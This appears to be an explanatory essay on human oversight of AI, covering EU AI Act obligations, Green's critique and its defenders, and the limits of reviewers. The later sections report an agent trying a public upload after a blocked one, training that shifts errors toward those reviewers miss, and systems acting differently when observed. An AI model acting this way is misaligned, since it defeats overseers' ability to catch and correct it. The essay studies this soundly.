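Remote biometric systems that identify people, such as by their faces, have a stricter rule. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person would catch 30% of wrong identifications and their mistakes were independent, the share that gets through would fall from 70% with one person to 49% with two. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

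These obligations do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review. Under the amending act, as published by the Council of the EU (2026), the part of the law that contains Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before those dates are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

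Article 14 says that oversight must be effective but does not set a minimum catch rate or explain how to measure one. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, compares checklists, which are simple but may not work, with experiments on real overseers, which take a lot of resources and would have to cover many different settings. A checklist would confirm that the permission prompts in Anthropic's study had a working button for refusing a command, but the researchers had to plant a command to find out how seldom people used it.

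The EDPS sets a more demanding standard, under which oversight is effective only if it tangibly improves outcomes. Telling staff about automation bias isn't enough to meet that standard. Urging Mackworth's volunteers to be attentive had no effect, and warning staff about over-reliance may not work either.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that these policies assume, without testing it, that people can do the job they are given, and the evidence suggests that they can't. Worse, having an overseer makes a faulty or controversial algorithm seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm it causes.

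Other research supports the first part of this argument. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made decisions with the help of a model's score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it increased the racial disparity in them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* points out that organisations often introduce AI because they hope it will decide better than human experts, yet ask the same experts to catch its mistakes.

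Defenders of oversight largely accept this evidence but reject the conclusion that people can't oversee AI. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* reports mixed results and argues that oversight can work, provided the overseer has enough power over the system, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions, and intentions that suit the role. Many failures in experiments come from settings that lack one of these conditions. Defenders can also point out that people in the coding experiment readily noticed defects when a check failed visibly, so better cues may help more than better overseers. Anthropic instead replies that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action.

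The disagreement depends largely on what an organisation would do without an overseer. Suppose 5% of a system's decisions are wrong and a reviewer catches 30% of those without spoiling any good decisions. The share of wrong decisions falls to 3.5%, so even a rather poor reviewer helps. But if the organisation accepts a worse system because a human will review it, and 8% of that system's decisions are wrong, then 5.6% will still be wrong after review, which is more than the first system would get wrong with no reviewer.

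Green proposes making institutions responsible. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and the public would have to be able to review and approve the plan before the agency adopted it. This is compatible with much of what the defenders want, since they also ask for evidence that oversight is effective. People caught so few errors in the experiments above that Green has good reason to put the burden of proof on the agency. But those experiments tested only a few tasks and interfaces, so they don't show that people can never oversee algorithms effectively.

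### Where the comparison with alarms breaks down

A fire crew usually finds out whether there was a fire. But if an AI system wrongly rejects a job applicant and the overseer approves the decision, the company may never learn that the applicant would have done well. Without such feedback, the overseer can't learn how often the system makes mistakes, and her employer can measure what share of them she catches only by inserting test cases.

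Unfairness is especially hard to detect by reviewing decisions one at a time, because it may not be visible in any single output. A refused loan can look reasonable on its own, even if the system refuses similar applicants from one group twice as often as those from another. Even an overseer who is good at spotting individual mistakes could miss this fault, because seeing it requires comparing many decisions.

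Checking an AI output can also take nearly as long as doing the work. An alarm operator can often look at a camera in seconds, but a programmer who wants to be sure about a long piece of code may have to work through its logic line by line. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) compares the time spent checking with the time lost to a missed error. In its example, checking every line of a short financial brief takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours, so a full check is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

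If writing the brief and properly checking the AI draft each take an hour, the break-even error rate rises to 10%. Above this rate, the AI draft saves no time, because checking it takes as long as writing the brief. Below it, the best choice is to accept the draft unchecked. A full check is therefore never clearly the best option, so real oversight depends on finding a quicker test that still detects most errors. The risk is that such a test misses serious problems, as when the silent defects in the coding experiment passed the automatic checks. If an agent writes both the code and its tests, one misunderstanding can make both wrong.

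Overseers with limited time want to check only the outputs most likely to be faulty. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Presumably the second system gave better clues about which work to review. Buyers usually compare accuracy scores, but they can't tell from them how much human labour a system will need.

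Such clues are harder to design for agents. A leak alarm detects signs of a leak, but an agent can go wrong in many ways, and many of its unusual actions are good solutions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that people who monitor agents need a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones. It also points out that the standard models of oversight were designed for systems that produce one output and hand it to a person.

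An agent's actions also build on each other. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes how an early error can remain in an agent's working state and cause several later ones. Each later command may look sensible given the one before it, so a person who approves them one at a time may never see a reason to refuse. She might do better to review the plan or the finished result, although by the time the result is finished, the agent may have done something she can't undo.

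AI errors often recur, because the same system makes thousands of decisions. This can make oversight easier. Suppose a fault affects 200 of 10,000 outputs. A reviewer who examines 150 outputs at random, and recognises the fault whenever it appears, has about a 95% chance of finding at least one example. If she then traces the cause, the developers can correct all 200. If the 200 errors were unrelated, the same review would find only about three of them on average.

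This advantage depends on the reviewer's catch rate. If she recognises only 13.6% of the faulty outputs, her chance of finding an example falls to about 34%, and she would need to examine roughly 1,100 outputs to get back to 95%. If she can't recognise the fault at all, examining more outputs won't help. Recurring faults can also all need attention at once, as the robotaxis' requests did during the power cut.

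Finally, an AI system can respond to oversight, whereas a smoke detector works the same way whether or not anyone is watching. The simplest response is to try something else after a refusal or other obstacle. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an upload to a company drive failed and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked the attempt. If an agent makes three different dangerous attempts at a task and an overseer has an independent 30% chance of catching each, the chance of catching all three is less than 3%.

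Training can gradually shift a system's errors toward those that reviewers miss. If developers reward a system for outputs that reviewers approve, it will make fewer of the mistakes that reviewers notice, but not necessarily fewer of the others. Suppose a system makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or half of the total. If training removes 45 of the obvious errors, reviewers will catch only about 17% of those that remain, even though they are as skilled as before and the system has improved.

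An AI system might also behave differently when there are signs that a person will review its work or that a case is a test. Its error rate in reviewed cases would then be a poor guide to its error rate in other cases, and reviewing more cases in the same way would not correct for this. Alarm research offers little help here, because faults in a chemical plant don't become rarer when someone checks for them.
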